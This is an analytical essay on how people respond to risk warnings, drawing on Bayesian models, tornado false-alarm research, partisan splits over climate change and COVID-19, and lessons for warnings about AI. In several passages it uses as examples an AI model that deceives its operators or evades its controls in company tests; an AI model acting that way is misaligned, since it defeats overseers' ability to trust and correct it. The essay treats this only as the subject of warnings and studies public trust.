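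The example can meet this stricter test. Two listeners agree that an honest source warns about 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, and that a dishonest source warns about 50% of dangerous systems and 70% of safe ones. Both start out thinking a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and they disagree only about how likely the source is to be honest. After a warning, the listener who thinks the source is 90% likely to be honest should raise her estimate of the danger to 37%, while the listener who thinks it is 10% likely to be honest should lower his to 9%.

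The warning should also lower both listeners' trust in the source. The first listener's confidence that the source is honest falls from 90% to 70%, and the second's falls from 10% to 3%. Both think danger is rare, so they expect an honest source to stay quiet most of the time and treat a warning as evidence of dishonesty. An honest source can therefore lose credibility by giving a warning, before anyone finds out whether the warning was true.

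In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one that it doesn't. Both sides became more convinced of what they already thought. Jern and colleagues show that this would be reasonable if each side believed that most experts disagreed with it and that researchers tend to find what they expect. With their numbers, a supporter who starts 80% sure should end up about 88% sure. They don't claim that the participants held these beliefs, only that the experiment can't rule it out.

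Plous's 1991 experiment on nuclear power is closer to the situation with AI. Supporters and opponents read the same description of a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained, and each group became surer of its existing view about whether nuclear power was safe. Someone who thinks breakdowns are inevitable will see the containment as a sign that the system works, while someone who thinks a safe plant doesn't break down will see the breakdown as a warning. When a company announces that it caught a model evading its controls, people can interpret the news in the same two ways.

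To test whether people reason this way, Jern and colleagues asked 417 people to diagnose an imaginary patient. Participants saw how common each of four diseases was, judged which of two classes the patient's disease belonged to, and then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, the figures gave them good reason to dismiss the result that went against their first judgement, and 43% became more certain, compared with 22% of a control group. In another, the evidence should have made them less certain, and 63% did become less certain, compared with 39% of controls. These results come from a version in which the experimenters pointed out that the tests could not both be right. Without that reminder, the most common response in the first condition was to become less certain. People moved in the direction Bayes' rule predicts more often than chance would explain, but many did not.

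Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) applied the same kind of model to climate change in *Rational Irrationality*. They found that a small group of American conservatives became less convinced of climate change when they learned about the scientific consensus, and attributed this to active distrust of climate scientists. These conservatives are like the listener in the third row of the table, who finds a warning reassuring.

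The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks models like these leave out the important fact that people can often predict which way their friends, work and reading will push their opinions. In *Rational Polarization*, he points out that a standard Bayesian's current opinion has to equal her best estimate of her future opinion. If she expects next year's warnings to leave her less worried, she should be less worried already. Dorst believes predictable polarisation can still be rational, but only if we give up some of the standard assumptions.

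This requirement can also be used to catch biased reasoning. If a warning lowers the suspicious listener's belief from 10% to 7%, the source's silence has to raise it to 16%, because the two results, weighted by their probabilities, must average 10%. People violate Bayes' rule, whatever they assume about an AI company's motives, if they treat its warning as proof that it is exaggerating and its silence as proof that there is nothing to worry about.

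### Protecting the group

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, has a less charitable explanation for why people divide over the same evidence. He describes identity-protective reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether its conclusion suits their group. A private individual's opinion about climate change or AI has almost no effect on the danger, but an opinion that offends friends and colleagues can do that person a lot of harm. People would then benefit from reasoning their way to the group's view, whether or not they notice themselves doing it.

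In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, Kahan blames this process for polarisation over climate change, gun control, nuclear power, the HPV vaccine and fracking. He doubts that many people define themselves by their ideology. In his view, they care about the people they have ties with, who tend to share their values, and political outlook is a convenient proxy for those ties. In the example, the listener would choose the row of the table by the conclusion it led to, considering the source honest if its warning suited her side and a profiteer if it didn't.

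Politically motivated reasoning is very hard to tell apart from ordinary distrust. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise the two standard ways of testing for it. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary which political side the result favours. In the other, they give everyone the same information but vary the party of the politician they attribute it to. If people rate the study or the information more highly when the result favours their side or the politician belongs to their party, researchers often conclude that political motivation is the cause.

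Both designs change more than the motivation. Suppose researchers describe a test of an AI model, telling half the participants that the model deceived its operators and the other half that it didn't. Participants who already thought such models deceptive might rate the test as better in the first version, just as anyone would doubt a thermometer that showed 50 degrees in January. A party label has a similar problem because it is an elite cue, a signal from politicians or commentators about what to think. A voter may take it as information because she expects her party's politicians to know more or to share her values.

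This criticism shows that many of the experiments people cite as evidence of identity-protective reasoning would have come out the same way without it, but not that such reasoning is rare. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) concludes that earlier work does not justify describing it as pervasive or inevitable.

Newer experiments give some reason to think that party cues partly fill a gap in people's knowledge. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and Mckay (2026) report two large experiments designed to avoid the weaknesses of earlier tests. Information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues on people's opinions of it, but getting people to think harder did not. If AI warnings work the same way, telling people what the test behind a warning involved should help more than urging them to reflect.

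The two explanations call for different remedies. If people reject a warning because they doubt the source's motives, a penalty for false alarms or a second source with different interests could change their minds. If they reject it because of what their group would think, even an excellent source would struggle to persuade them until someone inside the group repeated the warning. The explanations can also combine, since group loyalty can affect which institutions people trust.

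### False alarms and missed dangers

Listeners can also judge a source by its record. The cry-wolf effect is when people respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved false. Much of the best evidence on it comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019).

That rate alone doesn't make it sensible to ignore the warnings. A person in a warned area can reasonably think that a tornado probably isn't coming and still go to the basement, because sheltering takes only a few minutes and a tornado could be fatal. In general, a precaution is worth taking when the chance of harm exceeds the burden of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. The 14% belief in the example could justify a minor precaution against a dangerous AI system but perhaps not a burdensome one.

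False alarms do seem to lead to more casualties, though. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, holding other factors constant. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of severe weather about how they had responded to warnings, which casualty figures don't show. They estimated that the odds of a person taking any protective action were about 18% lower in a county whose false-alarm ratio was 10 points higher. Yet residents hardly seemed to notice the false alarms. Asked to rate how frequent they were from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although more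 than half the warnings in most areas were false. Once the researchers allowed for other factors, the true rate did not predict what people thought it was, but people who trusted their local forecasters more thought there were fewer false alarms.

It is hard to see how false alarms could change people's behaviour without changing their impression of how common such alarms are, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result. In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, however, Lim and colleagues found that counties' actual false-alarm ratios did not predict whether people took protective action. But the average ratio was about 87%, and in roughly 30% of cases it was 100%, so the study included few people from places with reliable warnings.

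*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast and advice from a decision aid. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the details. Salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. The researchers varied how readily the aid recommended salting, so that between 53% and 68% of its recommendations were false alarms.

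Among the 354 students in the analysis, trust rose modestly, from 2.3 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, as the false-alarm rate fell from its highest level to its lowest. Students followed the advice less closely at the highest and lowest false-alarm rates than at those in between. When the aid recommended salting only if the chance of freezing was at least 40%, it missed too many freezes to be much use. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 64%, the level the best policy produced, to 60% made no significant difference. Stating the chance of freezing alongside the advice worked better, improving the students' decisions and making them more likely to follow the advice.

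Forecasters face the same trade-off between false alarms and misses. Better instruments can reduce both, but at a given level of skill, a forecaster who demands stronger evidence before warning will issue fewer false alarms and miss more tornadoes. The National Weather Service appeared to put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms in 2012, according to Brooks and Correia's *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018). The share of tornadoes with advance warning fell from about two-thirds to about half, mostly because forecasters missed more of the weaker ones. The average notice for those they did warn of fell from 18.8 minutes to 15.6. Simmons and Sutter's estimates suggest that false alarms and short notice do about equal harm, so a trade in either direction would not save lives overall.

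The same trade-off applies to AI. Suppose the honest source in the example becomes stricter and warns about 50% of dangerous systems and 2% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, its false alarms fall from 90 to 18, and each warning raises the listener's belief that a system is dangerous to 74% instead of 50%. But the source misses 50 dangerous systems instead of 10. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a miss is, and a developer worried about its reputation may not weigh misses and false alarms as the public would.

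Explaining warnings can reduce the effect of false alarms. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) reports that false alarms generally don't make people less responsive to hazard warnings if they understand the basis for the warning. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also recommends openness to limit scepticism, but notes that warnings about hazards with many false alarms have become less effective over time. Nautilus' *Crying wolf in an age of alarms* reports that in Carnation, Washington, where a dam alarm has repeatedly sounded for no reason, the mayor has driven up to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming.

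Openness may be harder to achieve with AI because the public often can't tell a false alarm from an averted danger. If a company discovers that a model tends to deceive its operators and fixes it before release, the public sees nothing happen. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 41% of people defined a false alarm as a justified warning about something that didn't happen, and 35% as a warning that nobody should have issued. To judge whether an AI warning was justified, people would need to know what the company found and what it changed.

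## Why did climate warnings divide the American public by party?

In 1990, Republicans and Democrats were similarly worried about global warming. In March 2026, 82% of Democrats but only 28% of Republicans thought its effects had already begun. Climate science became more certain over those decades, so a lack of evidence can't explain the division. It probably arose because the parties' leaders took opposite positions and their voters followed. Industry campaigns gave sceptical politicians many of their arguments. Once a view on climate had become a mark of party loyalty, the Republicans and Democrats who knew most about the subject disagreed most.

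### How the gap opened

The national totals barely hint at any of this. Gallup's series, which Climate Advocacy Lab (2026) reproduces, begins in May 1989, when 35% of Americans worried a great deal about global warming. The figure was 44% in March 2026, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

The parties were moving in opposite directions. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found virtually no party difference in 1990 on global warming or five other environmental problems. On a 0-to-18 scale of concern about all six problems, a liberal Democrat scored about one point higher than an otherwise similar conservative Republican in 1990, and about four and a half points higher in 2010. By then, global warming divided the parties more than any other national problem Gallup asked about, including health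 care and illegal immigration. Gallup reported that the share of Republicans who worried a great deal about global warming peaked at 29% in 2000 and had fallen to 18% by 2017. It is now 6%, a record low.

The table shows responses to two Gallup questions over time. The older figures come mostly from the sociologist Riley Dunlap's analysis of a decade of Gallup polling (Dunlap, in *Climate-Change Views*).

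| What people believe | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of global warming have already begun | 1997 | 47% | 46% | 1 |
| The effects of global warming have already begun | 2008 | 41% | 76% | 35 |
| The effects of global warming have already begun | 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 |
| Human activity causes warming more than nature does | 2001 | 52% | 72% | 20 |
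| Human activity causes warming more than nature does | 2008 | 42% | 73% | 31 |
| Human activity causes warming more than nature does | 2026 | 28% | 90% | 62 |

On the first question, the gap was still only 13 points in 2001, according to Grist's *The partisan gap on climate change is widening*. Democrats moved nearly twice as far as Republicans on that question, though people often describe this history as Republicans ceasing to believe. Republicans did move further than Democrats on the cause of warming.

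The size of the gap also depends on what pollsters ask. In a Muhlenberg College (2025) poll, 94% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans said there is solid evidence of rising temperatures. In March 2026, 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans told Pew that warming is mostly due to human activity (Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026)). Pew let people answer that they weren't sure, which partly explains why its figures are lower than Gallup's. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans in the same Pew survey wanted the federal government to do more. About half of Republicans therefore accept that the planet is warming, but far fewer accept that human activity is the main cause, which is the explanation that would call for government action.

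### Organised doubt

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced how a small group of American physicists disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone layer and then climate change, often through think tanks with industry funding. The physicists only had to make the public think that scientists hadn't settled the matter, not prove that the planet was safe. In a 1998 plan, advisers to the American Petroleum Institute defined victory as the point at which average citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science".

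Exxon, later ExxonMobil, publicly stressed how uncertain global warming forecasts were, while most of its own scientists' projections proved accurate. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared all the known projections those scientists had recorded between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method of comparison, 63% to 83% were accurate. The projections averaged 0.2°C of warming per decade, in line with what government and university scientists were predicting at the time.

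This is strong evidence of what Exxon knew, but it doesn't show how far the industry's campaigns changed public opinion. The timing also makes it harder to blame those campaigns for the partisan gap. Fossil fuel companies and other manufacturers founded the Global Climate Coalition, their main lobbying group on the issue, in 1989. In 1997, Republicans were still as likely as Democrats to say that warming had begun.

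The campaigns may instead have held down belief in global warming among members of both parties. In 1997, only 48% of Americans thought most scientists believed global warming was occurring. Dunlap blames this kind of confusion partly on American journalists, who gave a modest number of contrarian scientists disproportionate space for the sake of balance. Readers who concluded from such coverage that experts were evenly divided were drawing a reasonable inference from a false picture of the evidence.

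The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* that there is "relatively little evidence" that the misinformation campaign directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way. George Marshall, the founder of the charity Climate Outreach, replies that oil companies and libertarian think tanks may not have created climate denial by themselves, but they did create the conditions for it. He also thinks a confident performer with a good story will usually beat a nervous scientist who can't speak without caveats.

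Both could be right if the arguments reached the public through politicians. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (Guber, 2017) recounts how conservatives fought the planned treaty on greenhouse gases between 1990 and 1997 by attacking the science as well as the cost. A think-tank report that hardly any voters read can still matter a great deal if a senator quotes it on television.

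### Following the politicians

Environmental protection used to have support in both parties. In 1990, the House of Representatives voted 401 to 25 to strengthen the Clean Air Act, and 89 senators voted in favour, including the Republican Mitch McConnell. Jim Inhofe, a Republican from Oklahoma, cosponsored the bill in the House. In February 2015, when he was a senator, Inhofe threw a snowball across the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming.

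The turning point seems to have been the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set limits on rich countries' emissions. According to Dunlap, conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh attacked both the evidence and the proposed cuts, and Republican leaders then became highly sceptical. Ordinary Republicans became more sceptical over the next decade. By 2013, the two parties' average scores on environmental votes in Congress were more than 70 points apart on a 100-point scale.

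That sequence suggests that voters were following elite cues, but there was also a recession and a run of extreme weather, among other things. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) tried to separate these influences. They combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of public concern from 2002 to 2010, then tested which factors were associated with its rises and falls. Politicians' statements and votes had one of the largest effects, along with the state of the economy. Media coverage also had an effect, but the amount of coverage largely depended on politicians and the economy. Extreme weather had no effect, and scientific information had very little.

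*Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress between 1996 and 2015, found that lawmakers changed how they discussed climate change in response to news stories and outside events. Some of politicians' apparent influence may therefore have begun with those events.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, found that Democratic politicians had more to do with Republican voters' doubts about climate change than Republican politicians did. They compared a measure of climate scepticism, built from nearly 200 opinion polls, with an automated analysis of news coverage going back to 1986. Scepticism, including among Republicans, was associated with messages from party politicians, especially Democrats. They also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans to better test cause and effect.

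A Republican who knows little about the atmosphere might see Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, on the news calling for urgent action. She can associate the issue with Democrats without studying any graphs. If she also thinks Democrats are always looking for reasons to regulate, she may discount the danger itself. Guber notes that the share of Americans who believed there was solid evidence of warming fell from 77% in 2006, when Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* was released, to 59% in 2010, with most of the drop among Republicans.

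I would not read this as proof that Gore did more harm than good.

There was a deep recession and a change of president in the same years, and concern about other environmental problems fell too. Polls pooled over time can't show which individuals changed their minds or what they had been watching. Merkley and Stecula's result is some evidence that a warning can lose an audience when the other party's politicians adopt it, but it is weaker evidence that silence would have worked better.

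A comparison with evolution strengthens the case for elite cues. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, studied two subjects on which many conservatives doubt the scientific consensus. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but made no difference to their doubts about evolution, which politicians seldom discuss. If conservatives simply distrusted scientists, the news should not have mattered so much more for climate change than for evolution.

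Hornsey, Harris and Fielding (2018) compared the United States with 24 other countries and found that the link between conservative views and climate scepticism was stronger and more consistent in the United States, and weak in most of the others. Conservatism therefore doesn't seem to require climate scepticism unless a country's politics has linked the two.

### More knowledge, wider division

Kahan and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,540 American adults, measuring their scientific literacy and skill with numbers and asking how serious a risk climate change posed. They grouped people by values instead of party, comparing those who favour hierarchy and individual freedom with those who favour equality and community. The two groups were further apart on the risk among people with high scores than among people with low ones. This suggests that Americans didn't disagree about climate change because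 some of them didn't understand science, since the best-informed should then have agreed with one another.

Kahan and colleagues attribute this to identity-protective reasoning, arguing that people who are good at handling evidence are also good at finding reasons to keep their group's view. Newer surveys show a similar pattern with education. In Pew's 2026 survey, 90% of Democrats with a postgraduate degree said warming is mostly due to human activity, compared with 63% of those with no education beyond high school. Among Republicans, the figure was about one in five at every education level. The most educated Republicans were more likely than the least educated to blame natural patterns (48% versus 29%).

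A simpler explanation is that people who know more about an issue usually follow politics more closely, so they also know better what their party's leaders think. Guber found that Republicans who said they understood global warming well were markedly less worried than those who said they didn't, while the reverse was true for Democrats. She takes this as a sign that people divide as they learn their party's cues. She also cites a study from 1997 in which the party divide was sharpest among people who knew little. Skill at defending one's group can't by itself explain why that pattern later reversed.

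The two accounts are fairly compatible if politicians first made climate change a party issue and party loyalty then kept it one. By that stage, the proposed remedy may matter as much as the evidence. In an experiment by Campbell and Kay (2014), Republicans were more willing to accept the same scientific statement about rising temperatures when it came with a free-market solution than when it came with government regulation.

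### What happens when people learn that scientists agree

Campaigners have often tried to narrow the gap by telling people that about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Yet in April 2026, only 58% of Americans said that most scientists think global warming is happening, according to NCSE's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026).

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov et al., 2024) tested the message on 10,527 people. Beforehand, participants guessed on average that 85% of scientists agreed. Reading the true figure raised their estimates substantially, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The effects on people's own opinions were much smaller: 0.06 for the belief that climate change is real, 0.10 for the belief that humans cause it and 0.05 for worry. Support for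 public action rose by 0.02, and the statistical analysis weakly favoured no effect. Adding that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis did not make the message more effective.

Participants on the right, and those who distrusted climate scientists, corrected their estimates more than others did, mostly because they had started further from the truth. The message did not backfire, which is more encouraging than Cook and Lewandowsky's finding that a small group of American conservatives became less convinced. But the participants were volunteers, two-thirds had a university degree, and only 362 were American. They also read the message without a politician or commentator telling them to ignore it.

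*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action, including a consensus message. The participants were 59,508 people in 63 countries, who took part between July 2022 and July 2023, according to *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*. Making climate change feel closer to home raised belief the most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. Stirring up negative emotions made people 12.1% more willing to share climate information online. To test behaviour, the study let participants do a tedious number-checking task to have real trees planted. None of the 11 approaches got them to do more of the task, and several led them to do less. Most of the benefits were limited to people who weren't already sceptical.

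By Dunlap's figures, the share of Republicans who thought most scientists believed in global warming rose from 39% to 56% between 1997 and 2008, while the share who thought its effects had begun fell from 47% to 41%. Many Republicans evidently learned what scientists thought without being persuaded.

### Why ozone was different

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the science. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production. The US Senate approved it 83 to 0 while Ronald Reagan, a Republican, was president.

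Better evidence doesn't explain why Americans responded differently to warnings about ozone and climate. When negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet established that CFCs had caused the ozone hole. Ozone science also faced organised doubt, and Oreskes and Conway found that some of the same people disputed both ozone and climate science. Republicans in Congress tried to undo the CFC phase-out in 1995, but companies had already invested in replacements and the attempt failed.

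Much of the difference came from the availability of substitutes. Americans had largely given up CFC spray cans in the 1970s without much trouble, and chemical companies expected they could replace the gases in refrigerators within years. Nobody could replace coal, oil and gas that quickly. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) points out that official estimates put the American cost of the Montreal Protocol at about $21 billion and the benefits in the trillions, whereas the Kyoto Protocol looked likely to cost the country more than it gained.

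Substitutes also changed the industry's position. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had resisted regulation for years. In 1986 it supported international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making the gases. It could expect to sell the replacements, and a treaty would also bind its foreign competitors. Oil companies had no comparable product to switch to.

Finally, voters never heard the parties' leaders take opposite sides. Some of Reagan's officials opposed the treaty, but Reagan supported it. The leaders may have agreed because of the first two differences, since politicians find it easier to agree when the remedy is cheap and the industry has stopped fighting it. With only one such case, it is impossible to say how much each difference contributed.

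### What carries over to AI

American opinion on AI looks more like opinion on climate change in 2001 than in 2026. Republicans and Democrats still differ only modestly in their confidence in AI companies and in the government to regulate AI. These are gaps in trust rather than in belief in a danger, and they may not grow. But the partisan gap on climate change did grow, within about ten years of politicians taking sides, and the partisan gap in OpenAI's reputation opened in only two years.

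AI companies, like oil companies before them, hold much of the evidence about the risks of their products, and their silence would do more damage. University and government scientists could predict global warming about as well as Exxon without seeing its files, but outsiders can't run their own tests on an AI model that a company keeps to itself. But AI companies have published some alarming findings about their own products, which oil companies rarely did. That makes outright denial less likely, although a company could still publish a warning and lobby against any law meant to address it.

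Consensus messages will be harder to use for AI risk than for climate change, because climate scientists overwhelmingly agree on the cause of warming, while AI experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. AI experts might agree on something narrower, such as whether a particular model deceived its operators in a test. Even then, the climate experiments suggest that the public would learn what experts think but change its own views only slightly.

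Whether AI has substitutes depends on the warning. If one model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can repair it or return to an older version, and customers can use a competitor's. A warning about a single model therefore resembles the one about CFCs. If the warning is that companies should stop building more capable models, there is nothing to switch to, and the companies and countries in the lead would have the most to lose. Their position would be closer to the oil industry's, and politicians would have much more reason to take opposite sides.

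## How did distrust shape the response to pandemic warnings?

Countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer COVID-19 infections, though this doesn't prove that trust was the cause. In the United States, Republicans took fewer precautions than Democrats from the first weeks of the pandemic, when nine in ten Republicans still trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that advises the public on disease. Republicans came to distrust it later. Democrats lost trust in 2025 and 2026, after a new administration replaced the agency's leaders and changed its advice on vaccines. Both parties' supporters had some good reasons for doubt, so it is hard to say how much of the distrust was mistaken.

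### Trust and infections in 177 countries

Before 2020, experts had scored countries on how well they could detect and contain an outbreak, and the United States came first on one of the main indices. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) estimated infections in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021, adjusting for conditions that governments can hardly change, such as altitude, season and population density. They then looked for links between infection rates and 28 features of each country. Preparedness scores had no meaningful link with infection rates, but fewer people caught the virus in countries where people trusted their government and each other more.

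To show how large these links were, Bollyky and colleagues imagined that every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, which ranks above about three-quarters of countries. If the links were causal, that much trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9%, and that much trust in other people would have reduced them by 40.3%. Both estimates have wide uncertainty ranges, roughly 6% to 18% for trust in government and 24% to 51% for trust in other people.

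Trust in other people may have had the stronger link with infections because people who expect their neighbours to ignore the rules have less reason to follow them. Trust in science had no statistically significant link, which suggests that scientists' good reputation may not be enough to get people to act on a warning.

These results come from comparing countries, so they can't show that trusting individuals were more likely to avoid infection. Bollyky and colleagues tested each feature separately, and countries with little trust between people also tend to have more inequality and corruption, which could account for part of the 40.3%. Most of the variation between countries remained unexplained. They did find that, among richer countries, those with more trust vaccinated more of their people, which is one likely route from trust to fewer infections. Larger reductions in people's movements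 were associated with low corruption but not with trust.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that countries with more trust in health workers also had more complete records, possibly because people there were more willing to get tested. More complete records would make trusting countries look worse than they were, so they probably don't explain the link between trust and fewer infections. Within the United States, *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* also linked greater trust between people to fewer deaths. Bollyky and colleagues cite surveys from Ebola outbreaks in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in which people who trusted their government were more likely to keep their distance from others and accept vaccines.

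### Behaviour divided before trust did

Most Americans trusted the CDC, their main health agency, when the pandemic began. *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that 85% trusted the agency's information at the outset, including 90% of Republicans in March 2020.

American politicians disagreed early about how serious the virus was. From January 2020, the Trump administration compared it to seasonal flu. Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021), in *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes*, recount that Democratic politicians talked mainly about health, while Republicans talked more about China and business. The researchers surveyed 3,000 adults between 20 and 23 March, a week after Trump declared a national emergency, and asked about 38 behaviours, worries and policy preferences.

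About 85% of people said they were already washing their hands more, and 77% were avoiding gatherings. But Democrats were 17 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar Republicans to avoid contact with other people, 12 points more likely to avoid gatherings and 9 points more likely to wash their hands more. These gaps were nearly always larger than those between college and high school graduates, or between people earning $150,000 and $50,000. Differences in news consumption, local rules and local deaths did not fully explain the partisan gaps.

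People may exaggerate in surveys to show loyalty to their side, but location data from mobile phones showed the same pattern. Allcott and colleagues (2020), in *Polarization and Public Health*, found less distancing in areas with more Republicans, after allowing for population density, public policies, and local cases and deaths. *The health costs of losing political representation* describes a separate study of 15 million phones that linked less distancing in Republican counties to more infections and deaths later. Unlike the phone data, the surveys identify which individuals are Republicans.

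*A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) combined phone data with 13,334 survey responses from April 2020 to February 2021 and found that the gap didn't close as people saw the virus for themselves, even among those at greater risk of dying.

Cues from political elites explain how the party gap in precautions began better than distrust of the CDC does, because Republicans were taking fewer precautions while nearly all of them still trusted the agency. Gadarian and colleagues point out that Republicans were more worried about Ebola than Democrats were when Barack Obama was president, so conservatives don't simply worry less about disease. They also warn that their survey can't establish what caused the party gap.

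Grossman and colleagues (2020) used phone data from about 3,100 counties and found that governors' recommendations to stay at home reduced movement about as much as later orders did. The recommendations had more effect in Democratic-leaning counties than in Republican-leaning ones. People in Democratic-leaning counties also responded more strongly to Republican governors than to Democratic ones, perhaps because Republicans who urged people to stay at home were going against their party's usual message.

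Responses divided along political lines in other countries too. In Canada, Liberal voters complied more with the rules than supporters of the Conservatives or the populist People's Party, according to *Regional and temporal patterns of partisan polarization during the COVID-19 pandemic*. *Political orientation and adherence to social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Barbieri and Bonini, 2021) found that people in Italian provinces with many protest voters virtually ignored distancing orders. In Brazil, where President Jair Bolsonaro dismissed the danger, *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality* (Lima, Costa and colleagues, 2024) found higher peaks of excess deaths in municipalities that gave him more votes.

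### The mask reversal

In early 2020, American officials told healthy people not to wear masks. On 29 February, Jerome Adams, the surgeon general, tweeted that people should stop buying them because they were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public and a shortage would put health workers at risk. On 8 March, Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known expert on infectious disease, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that there was no reason to be walking around with a mask. On 3 April, the CDC recommended cloth face coverings for everyone in places where distancing was difficult. Trump announced the change, stressed that it was voluntary and said he didn't think he would wear one himself.

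Officials knew in February that masks were scarce. Alex Azar, the health secretary, told senators that the national stockpile held about 30 million N95 masks, which filter out fine particles, and that health workers might need as many as 300 million. Officials also had genuine doubts about ordinary masks, because most trials against influenza had not shown a clear benefit. On 5 February, Fauci wrote in a private email that the typical drugstore mask was not very effective at keeping out the virus, and that masks were really meant to stop infected people from spreading it. The email, which became public in 2021, suggests that he believed what he was telling the public.

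But reserving masks for infected people works only if they know they are infected. By late February, hundreds of people on the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship quarantined off Japan, had tested positive without symptoms. It wasn't yet clear how easily such people passed on the virus, but more than a month before the advice changed, officials had reason to suspect that they did.

Officials later gave two different explanations. When the CDC changed its advice in April, Adams cited new evidence about people without symptoms. In June, Fauci told the financial news site *TheStreet* that public health experts had worried that health workers would run out of masks.

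Officials should change their advice when the evidence changes. But if they played down masks to protect the supply, people had learned that officials might shape a factual claim to get the behaviour they wanted, and had good reason to discount the next official reassurance. The February message was also hard to believe because it implied that masks protected nurses but not their patients. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made this argument in *The New York Times* on 17 March and urged officials to be honest about the shortage.

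Many people say that the reversal destroyed trust in public health, and some evidence supports this. SteelFisher and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,208 adults in February 2022 and found that people with less trust in health agencies mainly thought that recommendations were inconsistent or politically influenced. Something about the pandemic also seems to have done unusual damage to the CDC. Gallup found that Republicans' ratings of 13 federal agencies fell by an average of 25 points between 2019 and 2021, which it attributes largely to the change of president, but their rating of the CDC fell by 57 points.

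But the mask reversal alone is a poor explanation for a fall of that size. Supporters of both parties heard the same contradictory advice, but most of those who stopped trusting the CDC were Republicans. Democrats' trust stayed high throughout Joe Biden's presidency, according to KFF. The reversal also didn't stop people from following the new advice. In Pew surveys, the share of Americans who said they wore a mask in shops all or most of the time rose from 65% in early June 2020 to 85% in August, and it rose among Republicans too. The reversal probably did more harm later, as an example for anyone who already doubted the agency or wanted others to doubt it.

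An AI company or a government testing body could face a similar choice, for instance if publishing a weakness in a model would help attackers exploit it. Withholding the details and explaining why would be less risky than telling people there was nothing to worry about.

### Doctors, vaccines and deaths

Trust in doctors initially rose, then fell. *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024) cites a Gallup finding that the share of Americans who thought doctors had high ethical standards rose from 65% in 2019 to 77% in 2020. In the paper's own surveys, which covered 443,455 people over 24 rounds, the share with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. It fell substantially in every demographic group examined.

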